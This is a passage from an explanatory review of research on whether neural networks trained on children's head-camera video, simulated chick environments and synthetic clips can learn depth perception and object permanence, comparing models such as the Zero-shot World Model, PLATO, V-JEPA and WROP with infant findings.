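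A network's success at learning an ability from video doesn't show that babies learn it in the same way, or that they learn it at all. A network could probably learn to recognise drops from video of a rat's surroundings, but rats raised in the dark also avoid drops, so they don't need to learn this by looking.

A network's failure proves even less, because another network might succeed with the same video. A learnability result concerns a particular learner and particular data. For a result to tell us much about babies, the data should resemble what babies have seen by the age at which they have the ability, and the network shouldn't start with more help than a baby gets. Munakata's ball-and-barrier network started with too much help because its input already separated the objects, whereas the newer networks start from pixels.

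### Video from children's heads

Most of this work uses one of two video collections, SAYCam or BabyView. *BabyVLM-V2*, a project that trains networks on children's video, describes SAYCam as 478 hours of weekly recordings, made when the children were roughly 6 to 32 months old. SAYCam follows only three children. BabyView is newer and larger, and its 2025 release has 868 hours from 34 children. Most were between five months and three years old, but about 100 hours come from children aged three to five in a preschool.

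In some of the best-known early work with SAYCam, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on one child's video without labels, and the networks learned to distinguish many everyday objects. Vong and colleagues then trained a network on 61 hours of one child's video and the speech recorded with it, and the network learned to match some words to objects. These studies showed that a network could learn something useful from a child's view, but they mainly tested recognition and word learning.

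Networks trained on video of what children see have usually done much worse than similar networks trained on curated photographs. They also need a readout, the procedure that extracts an answer from a trained network. Researchers normally train the readout on labelled examples, such as pictures with the correct distances marked, but babies don't get such labels.

### The Zero-shot World Model

In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) removed the need for the labelled examples. A world model predicts how a scene will change, including after an action. "Zero-shot" means that the model does a task without being trained on it or shown examples of it.

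The network learns by filling in missing parts of a video. Each training example is a pair of frames 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. The program cuts each 256-by-256-pixel frame into 1,024 patches. The network receives the whole first frame and a random 10 per cent of the patches from the second, and predicts the rest. Training adjusts the network's connections to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted and real pixels. This is self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict parts of its own input.

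For example, if a child turns her head while a cat walks past, the first frame shows what the cat and the room look like. The few patches from the second frame show where some parts of each have moved. To fill in the rest of the second frame, the network has to work out how the whole cat moved and how the whole room shifted. It therefore learns to take the appearance of things from the first frame and their motion from the patches.

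Showing a trained network a few patches of a video's second frame greatly improved its predictions of the rest. Aw and colleagues tested the network on 100 internet clips and measured its errors only on patches that they never revealed. Revealing 1 per cent of the second frame cut the error by 65 per cent, and revealing 10 per cent cut it by about 90 per cent.

### Asking the network which point is nearer

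The network outputs only a predicted picture, so Aw and colleagues get other answers from it in three steps, which they call perturb, compare and aggregate. They make a small change to the input, compare the new prediction with the original one, and reduce the difference to an answer.

For depth, they use a stereo pair, two pictures taken at the same moment by cameras side by side. Suppose the scene contains a parked car and a house behind it. (The pixel numbers here are invented.)

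1. The network receives the left picture in place of the first frame and 10 per cent of the right picture in place of the second. It predicts the whole right picture.
2. The program paints a small white dot on the car in the left picture. The network predicts the right picture again from the same patches.
3. The program subtracts one prediction from the other. They differ most where the dot has turned up, which is 20 pixels to the left of its original position.
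4. The program does the same with a dot on the house, which turns up only 6 pixels to the left.
5. The car has shifted further, so the program answers that the car is nearer.

Steps 1 to 3 measure optical flow, the displacement of each point between two pictures. The shift between two side-by-side views is inversely proportional to distance, so in this example the house is about 3.3 times (20/6) as far away as the car. The test only requires ranking them by distance.

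The children wore one camera each, so the network never trained on stereo pairs. It can probably handle them because moving a camera sideways changes the picture in much the same way as switching from the left eye to the right, as long as nothing in the scene moves. The network could have learned this kind of change from the children's head movements and then applied it to stereo pairs.

The network also has no control over what it sees, somewhat like the carried kittens in Held and Hein's carousel, and it gets no information about how the child moved. Its success counts against the idea that a learner must match its own movements to changes in its view before it can tell near from far. But the children chose where to look and go, and their choices may have made the video easier to learn from.

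### How well it does

After training on the 868 hours of BabyView, the smaller version of the network, with 170 million adjustable connections, put 94.2 per cent of pairs of points in the right order. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Aw and colleagues say that their child-trained model exceeds 90 per cent, but the larger version, with a billion connections, scored 89.3 per cent. The gap between the two versions means little because the test has only 103 upright scenes and 61 upside-down ones. The two scores match 97 and 92 correct answers out of 103.

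People judging depth from a single picture scored 84.5 per cent, but the network had two pictures, so it is fairer to compare it with a system that other researchers trained on stereo pairs with known distances. That system scored 100 per cent.

Aw and colleagues also trained the network on 132 hours of video from one child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. It did about as well as the full version on most tasks. They then showed the network this child's video only once, in chronological order, shuffling clips only within windows of five minutes, half an hour or a day. Networks often forget earlier material when they train on data in order, but these versions also did about as well.

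The order of the video mattered much less than which parts of each frame the network had to predict. In the standard version, the network receives all of the first frame and a tenth of the second. Aw and colleagues compared this with symmetric masking, which hides the same share of both frames. The table gives results for the smaller network. "Matching" is a simpler readout that takes a patch in the first picture and finds the patch in the second with the most similar internal code. The motion score is the share of points placed correctly, averaged over several limits on the allowed error. The object score measures how closely the network's outline of an object overlaps with the correct one, where 1 is perfect.

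| Hidden during training | Depth, matching | Depth, white dot | Motion, white dot | Objects, moved patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of first frame, 90% of second | 87.2% | 94.2% | 61.6% | 0.496 |
| 90% of both | 69.5% | 71.8% | 54.2% | 0.479 |
| 45% of both | 54.3% | 73.8% | 48.2% | 0.213 |

The last version receives 55 per cent of each frame, which gives it the same total number of patches as the standard version. It has the same architecture and trains on the same video, but its depth score is about 20 points lower. The way the designers divide up the frames is therefore an important inductive bias. Two leading self-supervised methods also did poorly after training on BabyView, scoring 72.8 and 68.0 per cent on depth with the matching readout.

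With the white dot, the depth score rises from 87.2 to 94.2 per cent. But the first figure seems to come from all 164 scenes and the second from only the 103 upright ones, so the dot's real benefit could be smaller or larger. The choice of masking matters more for depth than the choice of readout.

### Depth early, objects late

Aw and colleagues tested the network at nine points during training to see when each ability emerged, which they defined as the point where the network had made 80 per cent of its eventual improvement. Depth came first, after 4.6 per cent of training. Simple physical predictions, such as what happens when a hand pushes one object into another, came at 8.7 per cent, motion at 17.4 per cent and picking out whole objects at 69.8 per cent or later.

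The researchers calculate that a full training run corresponds to about 95 days of a child's waking life, so 4.6 per cent would be between four and five days. The 4.6 per cent is an estimate, because they tested the network at 2.5 per cent and 5 per cent of training but not in between. Their margin of error for depth runs from 4.2 to 15.1 per cent.

Depth emerges before motion even though the depth readout works by measuring motion between the two pictures. The scoring probably explains this. A dot can land several pixels off and still show correctly that the car is nearer than the house, but the same error would lower the motion score. The order therefore partly reflects how demanding each test is, as Aw and colleagues acknowledge.

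The order in which the network's abilities appear also doesn't match babies' development very well. In the network, depth from two views comes first and whole objects come last. Two-month-olds can see a moving, partly hidden rod as one object if enough of it shows, and stereopsis, the ability to see depth by using both eyes, usually begins a month or two later. This is only weak evidence that babies and the network develop differently, because outlining an object in a cluttered photograph is much harder than noticing that a rod is in two pieces.

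### From the network to a baby

The youngest children in BabyView were about five months old, and the child in the 132-hour version was nine months old when her recordings began. By five months, most babies can already use motion and disparity to see depth, so the network learned from views recorded after that ability usually develops. Older babies may also provide better training data because they sit up, handle toys and crawl. Aw and colleagues have shown that a network can learn to judge depth from what an older baby or toddler sees, but they have not yet shown that it can do so from the first three months of life.

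The camera is also much sharper than a newborn's eye, but the images the network receives may be no finer than what a newborn sees, because Aw and colleagues shrink each frame until its shorter side is 256 pixels. If those pixels covered 80 degrees of the child's view, there would be 3.2 pixels per degree. A pair of stripes, one dark and one light, takes at least two pixels, so the images could show at most 1.6 pairs per degree. A newborn with 20/400 vision can see about 1.5. The shrunken images still show faint contrasts and colours that a newborn would miss.

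A more serious difference is that the researchers supply the readouts. For depth, the network has to learn where a point in one picture appears in the other. The researchers supply the second view, the procedure for finding the point in it, and the rule that points that shift further are nearer, so the network did not learn depth perception from video alone. A baby would need something in her brain to do the same job. This is plausible for stereopsis, since evolution could easily have built in a way of comparing the two eyes' images.

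The researchers built even more into the readout for objects. To find an object's outline, the program moves one patch of it and holds the corners of the picture still, to signal that the camera hasn't moved. The network predicts what else will move, and the program counts whatever moves with the patch as part of the same object. The program repeats this in eight directions. The network learned from video which parts of a scene tend to move together, but the researchers supplied the idea that such parts form one object. That idea is very close to the principle of cohesion in Spelke's theory of core knowledge.

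The tests don't cover object permanence. The network compares two frames less than half a second apart during training and has no memory of anything earlier. Aw and colleagues considered violation-of-expectation tests but decided that these mostly measure working memory, so a failure would be weak evidence about the model's grasp of physics. That is a reasonable choice for a two-frame model, but their results therefore bear only on depth perception.

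### "Architectural nativism"

Aw and colleagues call their conclusion a form of "architectural nativism". They propose that the brain's architecture, its learning rule and the readouts form a small, fixed scaffold that is innate, and that everything the network represents about the world comes from experience. The readouts are short procedures, so genes might be able to specify them, but detailed knowledge would be much harder for genes to store. Aw and colleagues also allow that children may learn the readouts.

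Aw and colleagues present this as a middle way between two positions. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argues in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods with plenty of data and computing power beat methods with hand-built knowledge. Many cognitive scientists hold that children need strong expectations about the world before they can learn from it. Aw and colleagues reply that scale is enough when data are abundant, but that built-in structure helps when data are limited, as they are for a child.

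The results weaken the claim that children's visual experience is too poor to support learning about depth. This is a significant test because depth perception was one of Spelke's strongest candidates for innate knowledge. But the case for innateness also rests on evidence from newborns' size constancy and from rats raised in the dark, and showing that a network can learn depth perception doesn't explain that evidence away.

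It is also unclear how much architectural nativism differs from core knowledge. If a baby's brain has an innate procedure that treats whatever moves together as one object, a nativist could fairly call that innate knowledge of objects. Aw and colleagues would disagree mainly about how much the procedure contains. Their ablations show that the structure matters to a network, but only experiments on babies or animals can show which parts a baby has.

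### Starting with blur

Newborns have blurry vision and see little colour, and Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* that this helps them learn. The idea comes partly from children who had cataracts removed early in life. When these children began to see, their vision was sharper than a newborn's, and they later had trouble noticing changes in how the features of a face were arranged.

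Cai and colleagues trained networks on videos that circle around everyday objects. Over 30 passes through the data, they reduced the blur and increased the colour, each in five stages. They also trained the networks to give similar internal codes to neighbouring frames. A comparison network received images with the same mixture of blur and colour, but in random order.

To test depth perception, the researchers trained a readout to judge whether a green arrow was closer than a red ball in labelled, computer-generated scenes. The network that started with blur did better than the comparison network, whose accuracy levelled off at 61.5 per cent. The blur-first network's accuracy rose sharply around the fifth pass. But the first stage lasted ten passes, so the images were still at their blurriest and greyest then. Starting with blur may have helped, but the later sharpening can't have caused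 the jump.

Cai and colleagues then built a simulated visual cliff, consisting of three pictures of a drop as a crawling baby might see it. The network got the depth order right in all three, while the comparison network did not. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The task also didn't test whether the network would avoid the drop, because the network only classified whether an arrow was closer than a ball. It had only the pictorial cues in a still image, whereas a real baby at the edge can also use motion and disparity.

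The researchers conclude that depth perception is not innate and that early visual experience produces it. The experiment can't show this, because the network started with random connections and a baby may start with more than that. Any depth sensitivity the network had at the end must have come from training or from its architecture. The labels are another problem, because the researchers gave the readout the right answer for thousands of scenes.

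The results with children's video are more useful. Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of network on about 35,000 frames from one SAYCam child, using the staged images for the first 30 per cent of training and ordinary ones afterwards. All four scored 2.8 to 8.1 points higher on the arrow-and-ball test than after standard training, and the best reached 78.9 per cent. So a newborn's poor eyesight need not hinder learning about depth, and could help slightly. However, the child was at least six months old in the recordings, so the researchers blurred an older baby's views rather than using a newborn's.

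### Good enough for depth, poor for words

Despite the success with BabyView, networks may not be able to learn everything a child learns from the same video. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of network on BabyView's pictures and speech, then tested whether they could match words and sentences to pictures. The tests used words from the training video. The networks scored 53.6 and 50.5 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The same two designs scored 66.5 and 61.9 per cent after training on a similar quantity of captioned photographs.

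A caption describes its picture, but people around a baby often talk about things that are out of view or happened earlier. Lin and colleagues measured how closely words and pictures matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. BabyView scored 0.012 and the captioned photographs 0.916. To test whether the mismatch caused the poor results, they shuffled the photographs' captions. One network's score fell only from 66.5 to 64.6 per cent when they shuffled half the captions, but dropped to 48.8, about chance, when they shuffled them all.

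Their tests of vision alone gave better results. A network trained on BabyView scored about 51 on a set of object recognition tests, compared with 76 for a standard network trained on far more images. On a combined score for depth and counting, the gap was much smaller, at about 38 compared with 43.5. These tests used readouts trained on labelled examples, and the combined score doesn't separate depth from counting. Still, the pattern makes sense, because every movement of a child's head provides information about depth, while only a few of the words she hears name what she is looking at.

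Weak vision may also be part of why networks have difficulty learning words. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) reports that networks benefit much more from additional children's video when their image-processing part has already trained on internet data than when it has trained only on children's video. Children do learn words from this kind of experience, so the networks' failure reflects the limits of current methods more than the limits of the data. If Aw and colleagues had tried only symmetric masking, they might have wrongly concluded that the data were insufficient for learning depth.

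### Networks raised like chicks

Head cameras record only part of what a child sees, and only after the first few months. Researchers can match a network's training images more closely to what a chick sees, because the chick sees only a white box with two monitors. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes how the Wood laboratory built virtual copies of its boxes in a video game engine and recorded what an artificial chick would see as it moved through them.

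The experiment tested how well chicks and neural networks recognise an object from new viewpoints. For their first week, 35 chicks saw one object turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, they had to tell that object from an unfamiliar one in 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new, and they did well. The researchers trained networks on 10,000 simulated images from the same environments and gave them the same choice. Convolutional networks trained with five different methods scored between 68.5 and 82.6 per cent.

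Some of that success did not depend on training. An untrained convolutional network with 34 layers scored 76.1 per cent, because its built-in filters produced codes that a readout could use. One with 10 layers scored 60.1 per cent untrained and 88.9 per cent after training with the best method. Readers can therefore tell little about learning from a trained network's score unless researchers also report its untrained score.

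A smaller network, with only four layers, gives a clearer example of learning. It scored 52.5 per cent before training, close to guessing, and 77.2 per cent after learning to give similar codes to images close together in time, as the laboratory's retinal-wave networks did. Transformers, which lack the built-in filters, also learned the task this way and did as well as the chicks or better. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), an earlier paper about the same chick experiment, had already used time as a teaching signal for transformers.

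Nearly all the networks that learned from time also did well or badly on the same viewpoints as the chicks. This is better evidence of a similar learning process than a similar overall score would be, but it isn't conclusive, because some views of an object could be difficult for almost any visual system.

The main readout gave the networks an advantage that the chicks didn't have. The researchers trained the readout on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, while each chick had seen one object from one range. The networks still beat chance when the readout was trained on only one range. In another test, which used no labels, the researchers measured how accurately each network reconstructed pictures of each object. Most of the networks reconstructed the familiar object better, as would be expected if they recognised it.

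Networks trained instead on head-camera video of adults going about their day recognised the chick's object about as well as those trained in the virtual chamber. Many kinds of varied, continuous views may therefore be enough for this task, not only views of the chick's surroundings. That makes it more plausible that a chick could learn to recognise objects from what it sees in its bare box, but it also means that the networks' success is not specific to what chicks see.

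Continuity over time may be more important. When Pandey and colleagues repeated their experiment on simulated retinal waves with the frames in scrambled order, their networks no longer developed sensitivity to edges or shapes. This fits the finding that chicks raised with jumping objects have trouble recognising them. But the networks were trained to treat frames close together in time as similar, so we would expect scrambling to ruin the training. The parallel suggests that chicks may learn in a similar way, though other learning rules could also depend on smooth motion.

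None of this work with chick-matched networks tests depth perception directly. One network arranged its internal codes by the artificial chick's distance from the object, but it could have done this using only the size of the object's image. Unlike the chicks tested by Wood and colleagues, the networks also didn't have to find a companion that had gone behind a screen.

To test that, researchers would need an artificial chick that can act. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* describes a method that could be adapted. The researchers put different learning programs into artificial chicks, raised them in virtual chambers and tested them as they had tested real chicks, on recognising an object against new backgrounds. Researchers could give the two-screen test to an artificial chick raised without ever seeing one thing hide another.

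## Tests of object permanence in AI systems

The Zero-shot World Model learned to judge depth from children's video, but Aw and colleagues did not test it on hidden objects. Other researchers have tested video networks this way since 2018, using a version of the violation-of-expectation method. They measure the error in a network's predictions instead of how long an infant looks.

### Prediction error in place of looking time

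Researchers can test a network that predicts video by measuring its prediction error, which is the size of the difference between the next few frames it predicts and the frames that actually follow. They show the network two videos that match except that one breaks a physical rule, and the network passes if its error is larger for the impossible one. Random guessing would be right half the time. Researchers often call the error "surprise", though it need not resemble a feeling.

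*IntPhys* (2018), an early benchmark of this kind, tests object permanence, shape constancy, and continuity. Its training videos contain only possible events, so a network trained on them, like a baby, gets no examples of objects ceasing to exist.

One test in a later set resembles Spelke's experiment with two screens. The designers start with two possible videos. In one, a ball rolls behind a pillar, crosses a gap, passes behind a second pillar and comes out. The other has no ball. They then splice these into two impossible videos. In the first, the ball goes behind the left pillar and comes out from behind the right one without crossing the gap. In the second, a ball appears in the gap but never goes behind the left pillar or comes out from behind the right one. All the frames come from the possible videos, so a system can't tell from any single frame whether a video is possible.

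In an invented example, two networks predict whether a ball will appear, first in the gap and then at the far side, and each wrong prediction counts as one error. One network predicts an empty scene whenever the ball is out of sight, while the other keeps track of the ball.

| Video | Errors if the network forgets the ball | Errors if it keeps track |
|---|---|---|
| Ball crosses the gap (possible) | 2 | 0 |
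| No ball (possible) | 0 | 0 |
| Ball skips the gap (impossible) | 1 | 2 |
| Ball appears only in the gap (impossible) | 1 | 2 |

The forgetful network makes two errors on the possible videos and two on the impossible ones, so its error counts don't distinguish between them. The other network makes no errors on the possible videos and four on the impossible ones. Using all four videos matters because a network can make more errors when an object moves, whether or not the motion is possible. The forgetful network, for example, makes more errors on the ordinary rolling ball than on the ball that skips the gap.

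### PLATO and built-in objects

The two-pillar test comes from a 2022 study by Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind, *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*. They tested whether a network learns physics better if it divides a scene into objects, as Spelke thinks infants do. Their network, PLATO, gives each object a separate slot and a short code describing it. It predicts each object's next code from the recent history of all the objects. For comparison, they built "flat" networks that use one code for the whole scene.

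All the networks trained on the same 300,000 computer-generated clips, in which objects rolled, collided, fell and went under covers. None of the clips showed the events in the tests. The table gives the average accuracy of PLATO and of the better flat network, which had about four million more adjustable connections in the part that makes predictions.

| Principle | PLATO | Flat network |
|---|---|---|
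| Continuity | 89% | 71% |
| Objects persist | 68% | 51% |
| Solidity | 72% | 50% |
| Objects keep their properties | 66% | 49% |
| Moving objects change direction lawfully | 73% | 69% |

Without further training, PLATO also passed two versions of the drawbridge test that another group had made, scoring 79 and 97 per cent. The psychologist Susan Hespos, who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that learning from experience goes far but has limits.

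However, the researchers gave PLATO the outline of every object in every frame and labeled which object was which over time. When a ball came out from behind a pillar, the program therefore put it in the same slot as before. A baby has to work out for herself that the ball that comes out is the one that went in, which is a large part of object permanence. Still, PLATO failed the tests before training, so the slots alone were not enough to pass them.

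The comparison suggests that built-in objects are a useful inductive bias, particularly when the tests differ from the training clips. In preliminary work, the flat networks came closer to PLATO when the training clips were more like the tests.

PLATO needed little data. Its accuracy averaged 75 per cent after training on 50,000 clips, which Piloto and colleagues describe as 28 hours of visual experience, or two seconds a clip. But their figure of 52 days for the full set implies 15 seconds a clip, which would make 50,000 clips last almost nine days.

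### V-JEPA: no objects supplied

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested whether Meta's V-JEPA network could learn the same kind of physics without having object slots or receiving outlines.

During training, the program hides large blocks of a video. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the visible parts into internal codes. Another part, the predictor, uses these to predict the codes of the hidden parts. The network therefore doesn't have to predict every pixel, and can ignore details such as exactly how each leaf on a tree will move. At test time, the program hides the future instead, and the surprise score at each moment is

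surprise = average of |predicted code − actual code|

The researchers average this over the whole video and compare the possible and impossible versions.

The best V-JEPA model scored 98 per cent on IntPhys. The researchers also trained a smaller version five times on instructional videos. It averaged 86 per cent on the object permanence tests in IntPhys and 71 per cent on those in *GRASP* (2023), a simulated benchmark designed for AI models that use language. On InfLevel, which uses films of real objects, it averaged 72 per cent. Untrained copies scored between 51 and 54 per cent, so the architecture alone cannot explain these results.

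V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks on GRASP's tests of solidity, collisions and constant colour, or on InfLevel's tests of solidity and gravity. We can learn little from the InfLevel failures, because V-JEPA was not shown the earlier clip that a viewer needs to know what the objects are like. The GRASP failures are more informative. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos. Or a learner may have to handle objects to learn how they interact, which would fit Piaget's view.

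The researchers also trained V-JEPA on less video. With only 128 hours of unique footage, it still scored above 70 per cent on all three IntPhys properties. But they kept the total amount of training the same, equivalent to 30 years of video, so the network went over those 128 hours about 2,000 times. The kind of footage mattered more than the amount. A network trained only on short clips of people moving and handling things scored close to chance.

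Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can understand intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. This is a reasonable claim about what a network can learn, but it isn't evidence that babies learn this way. It also weakens the case for built-in objects that seemed to follow from PLATO's results, though slots may help most when the training data are as narrow as PLATO's. The scores are somewhat inflated, because for most tests the researchers chose whichever length of preceding video gave the best result. With one fixed length throughout, V-JEPA did a little worse but stayed above chance.

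### IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) made the tests harder. Its 1,416 videos have realistic scenery, shadows and often a moving camera, and objects stay out of sight for longer. The table gives percentages, where 50 is chance level.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | Permanence, fixed camera | Permanence, moving camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 63.5 | 67.7 |
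| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 57.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 64.4 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 53.8 | 59.6 | 58.8 |
| People | not reported | 96.4 | 100 | 99.3 |

The models' scores are the best of several runs. V-JEPA and the other predictive networks also had an easier task than people, because they could compare the two versions of an event, whereas people judged one video at a time. Even so, V-JEPA did little better than guessing. On the original IntPhys it had been nearly perfect, and Garrido and colleagues had found it at least as accurate as people. Most of its ability on that benchmark evidently depended on simple scenes and short disappearances. Part of the problem is memory, since V-JEPA takes in only about three seconds of video at once.

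Newer results on IntPhys 2 mostly come from probes, which are readouts that researchers train on labelled examples. A probe can find information that the network's own predictions don't use. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) probed several video generators and encoders, which all scored between about 55 and 68 per cent. On the original IntPhys, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) found that probes of V-JEPA 2 were near chance in the early layers but reached 85 to 95 per cent from about a third of the way through the network. So more than a year after IntPhys 2 appeared, realistic scenes were still much harder than simple ones, even for probes.

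### What makes the error go up

A network can pass a test of this kind for the wrong reason, just as a baby can look longer at an event for the wrong reason. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, showed V-JEPA 2 a falling ball with either a solid platform or an opening beneath it. In both scenes, the ball either stopped at the level of the platform, which is possible only if the platform is there, or kept falling, which is possible only if there is an opening.

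V-JEPA 2's error was higher, on average, when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. If the researchers had used only the opening, they would have concluded that the network had learned that unsupported things fall, and if only the platform, that it predicted balls would pass through solid surfaces. Its error seems to have depended on the ball's motion. Rivera and colleagues made much the same objection to the drawbridge experiment, arguing that babies simply prefer to watch a bigger swing.

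The raw size of the error was also a poor guide to whether an event was possible. When Hristov and colleagues chose a cut-off on one set of videos and applied it to another, it wrongly marked about 69 per cent of the possible events as impossible.

Researchers can also check where in the picture the error occurs. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) trained a V-JEPA network on BabyView and tested it on PLATO's five principles. They compared the error over the whole picture with the error only at the place and time of the violation. At an early stage of training, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the network was right by the whole-picture measure but wrong by the local one.

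At that stage, accuracy was not above chance overall on either measure, with 66 pairs correct by the first and 71 by the second. By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs, but accuracy had improved only modestly. A similar network trained on SAYCam scored about 80 per cent on continuity by the whole-picture measure and 54 per cent by the local one. So far, the evidence that networks can learn about hidden objects from children's video is much weaker than the evidence that they can learn about depth from it.

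Xu and Cai point out that infant research has the same problem. In some experiments, babies' total looking time showed no reaction, but where they looked or how their pupils changed from moment to moment did.

### What a predictor keeps of a hidden ball

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested object permanence more directly. They hid a ball from V-JEPA 2 and compared the network's prediction for the hidden region with the encoder's codes for two versions of the scene, one with the ball still there and one without it. If the network keeps track of the ball, its prediction should be closer to the code for the scene with the ball.

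With a moving ball, the prediction was closer to the first version in 92 per cent of 60 scenes just after the ball disappeared, but in none about a quarter of a second later. Predictions were better when the ball had stopped before it disappeared, but even the best of the three sizes of V-JEPA 2 placed it where it had stopped in only 41 per cent of scenes on average. A program that copied the last visible view would have scored 97 or 98 per cent.

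For the whole three and a half seconds after a box closed over the ball, a probe could tell from the encoder's codes whether the ball was inside. But after half a second, the same probe found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2 per cent of scenes. The predictor did not use the information in the encoder's codes. This is somewhat like Munakata's model, in which the memory of a toy was strong enough to guide looking but not reaching.

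Xie and Alanwar suggest that V-JEPA 2's training may be responsible. It hides the same region of the picture throughout a clip, so the predictor can often fill the gap using what surrounds it at that moment rather than what was there before. In line with this, when they also hid 90 per cent of the surroundings, as in the original training, one version of the network retained information about the moving ball for about 1.1 seconds. The choice of what to hide also strongly affected how well the Zero-shot World Model learned depth.

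The problem was easy to fix in a narrow case. The researchers trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on artificial scenes in which a ball went into a box and the box later opened. Afterwards, it predicted the ball inside the box in 100 per cent of scenes, up from 5 per cent, and did not predict a ball in boxes that had never held one. Its score on IntPhys also rose, from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent, but training without any boxes raised the score too. So for these networks, at least, a higher IntPhys score doesn't mean a better memory for hidden objects.

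### Video generators and WROP

Because a video generator's output is visible, researchers can hide an object and check whether the generator brings it back. *MemoBench* (2026) tests whether objects reappear properly after leaving the view. No model scored above 0.6 on this measure, where higher is better. Some models scored well for consistency by hardly moving the camera, so little went out of view.

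Objects can also change while out of view. A burning candle, for example, should be shorter when the camera returns to it. *WorldMemBench* (2026) tests such changes in 60 of its 260 cases. HY-WorldPlay, the model that best preserved static scenes, started only 31.7 per cent of the events it was supposed to show. A generator that freezes whatever is out of view would do well on most tests of object permanence, so detecting this failure requires a test with moving or changing objects.

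WROP (World Reasoning with Object Permanence) is the largest attempt so far to train AI models in object permanence. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 small programs that each generate one kind of event, 90 for object permanence and 60 for solidity. Many are based on infant experiments. Each program made 10,000 training clips that vary in features such as colour and lighting, 1.5 million clips in all. The test has 300 questions, two from each program. For each question, a model receives the first half of a clip and a written prompt and must produce the second half.

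In one question, a ball sits under one of three identical cups on a turntable. The turntable makes half a turn, and the model has to lift the cup that is now at the back. Seedance 2.5, a commercial model, turned the cups correctly but then lifted the one at the front, where the ball had been before the turn, and showed the ball there. This resembles the A-not-B error in babies, though the causes may be quite different. In another question, three balls roll into a tunnel, but Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 showed four balls at the end.

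Zhang and colleagues also tuned an existing model on the clips to create PWM-WROP, which has 16 billion adjustable connections. Twenty people compared its videos with those of 13 other models in pairs, without knowing which model had made each video. The researchers converted the viewers' choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. PWM-WROP came third with 1,680 points, behind Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, which tied on 1,724. It ranked first among the four models that continue a video directly from its last frame, 222 points ahead of the next.

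Elo ratings rank the models but do not give a pass rate. A lead of 222 points means that people would be expected to prefer PWM-WROP's video about 78 per cent of the time. That could happen if it got nearly every question right, or nearly every one wrong in a less obvious way. The raters also judged how natural the motion looked and how well the video matched the prompt, not only whether objects persisted. With only 361 comparisons, many of the differences in rank could be due to chance.

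The effect of the training is also hard to judge. The test questions come from the same 150 programs as the training clips, and no other model had trained on clips from those programs. The ranking omits the original model, Cosmos3-Nano, so there is no direct comparison of before and after. PWM-WROP ranked first at revealing still objects after a screen had moved past them, but eighth at collisions. WROP makes it plausible that training on particular kinds of hiding helps a generator with those kinds. To find out whether the model has learned something more general, researchers could leave a whole family of tasks out of the training, such as all those with containers, and then test the model on that family.

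A video generator can also fail because it can't render an outcome it has predicted correctly. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with visible rather than hidden objects. It gave 11 video models pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes, such as a box just short of tipping off a table and the same box slightly further out. The best model got both outcomes right in 18.3 per cent of pairs. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, and always showing the same outcome would score zero. When the researchers told the models what should happen, the best score rose to 73.7 per cent. Most of the failures therefore came from predicting the wrong outcome, but even the best model failed to show the outcome it was told in over a quarter of pairs.

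### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take in pictures or video and answer in words. Researchers cannot usually measure these models' prediction error on a video, so they ask the models which of two videos is impossible, or whether a single video is possible. In the V-JEPA study, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL were close to chance at this. In the IntPhys 2 study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of the four vision-language models, scoring 64 per cent on object permanence when the camera was still.

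These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones may do better. In the newest comparison, Luo and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on the same pictures as the video models. Gemini changed its answer 61 per cent of the time when a small shift of an object changed the true outcome, and 15 per cent of the time when an equally small shift made no difference. The video models changed their answers about equally often in both cases. A vision-language model can therefore work out some physical outcomes from a picture that the video models can't, but none of these pictures tests whether it can keep track of a hidden object.

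Zhang and colleagues used human judges for WROP because earlier studies had found that vision-language models lack core knowledge of objects. But the models may have this knowledge, since any of them can explain that a ball behind a screen still exists, having learned from a lot of text that says so. When a model misses an impossible event, it has probably failed to follow the video or to apply what it knows to it. In the IntPhys 2 study, the Gemini models received only one frame for each second of video, and the researchers had to slow the videos down to compensate. A model could easily miss a ball disappearing under those conditions.

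### Memory, regularity or object

A network might pass a test of object permanence in at least three ways. It might have a fading memory of recent frames. It might have learned a regularity, for example that balls which go into tunnels come out. Or it might represent a particular object as still being in a definite place, and use that representation for whatever comes next.

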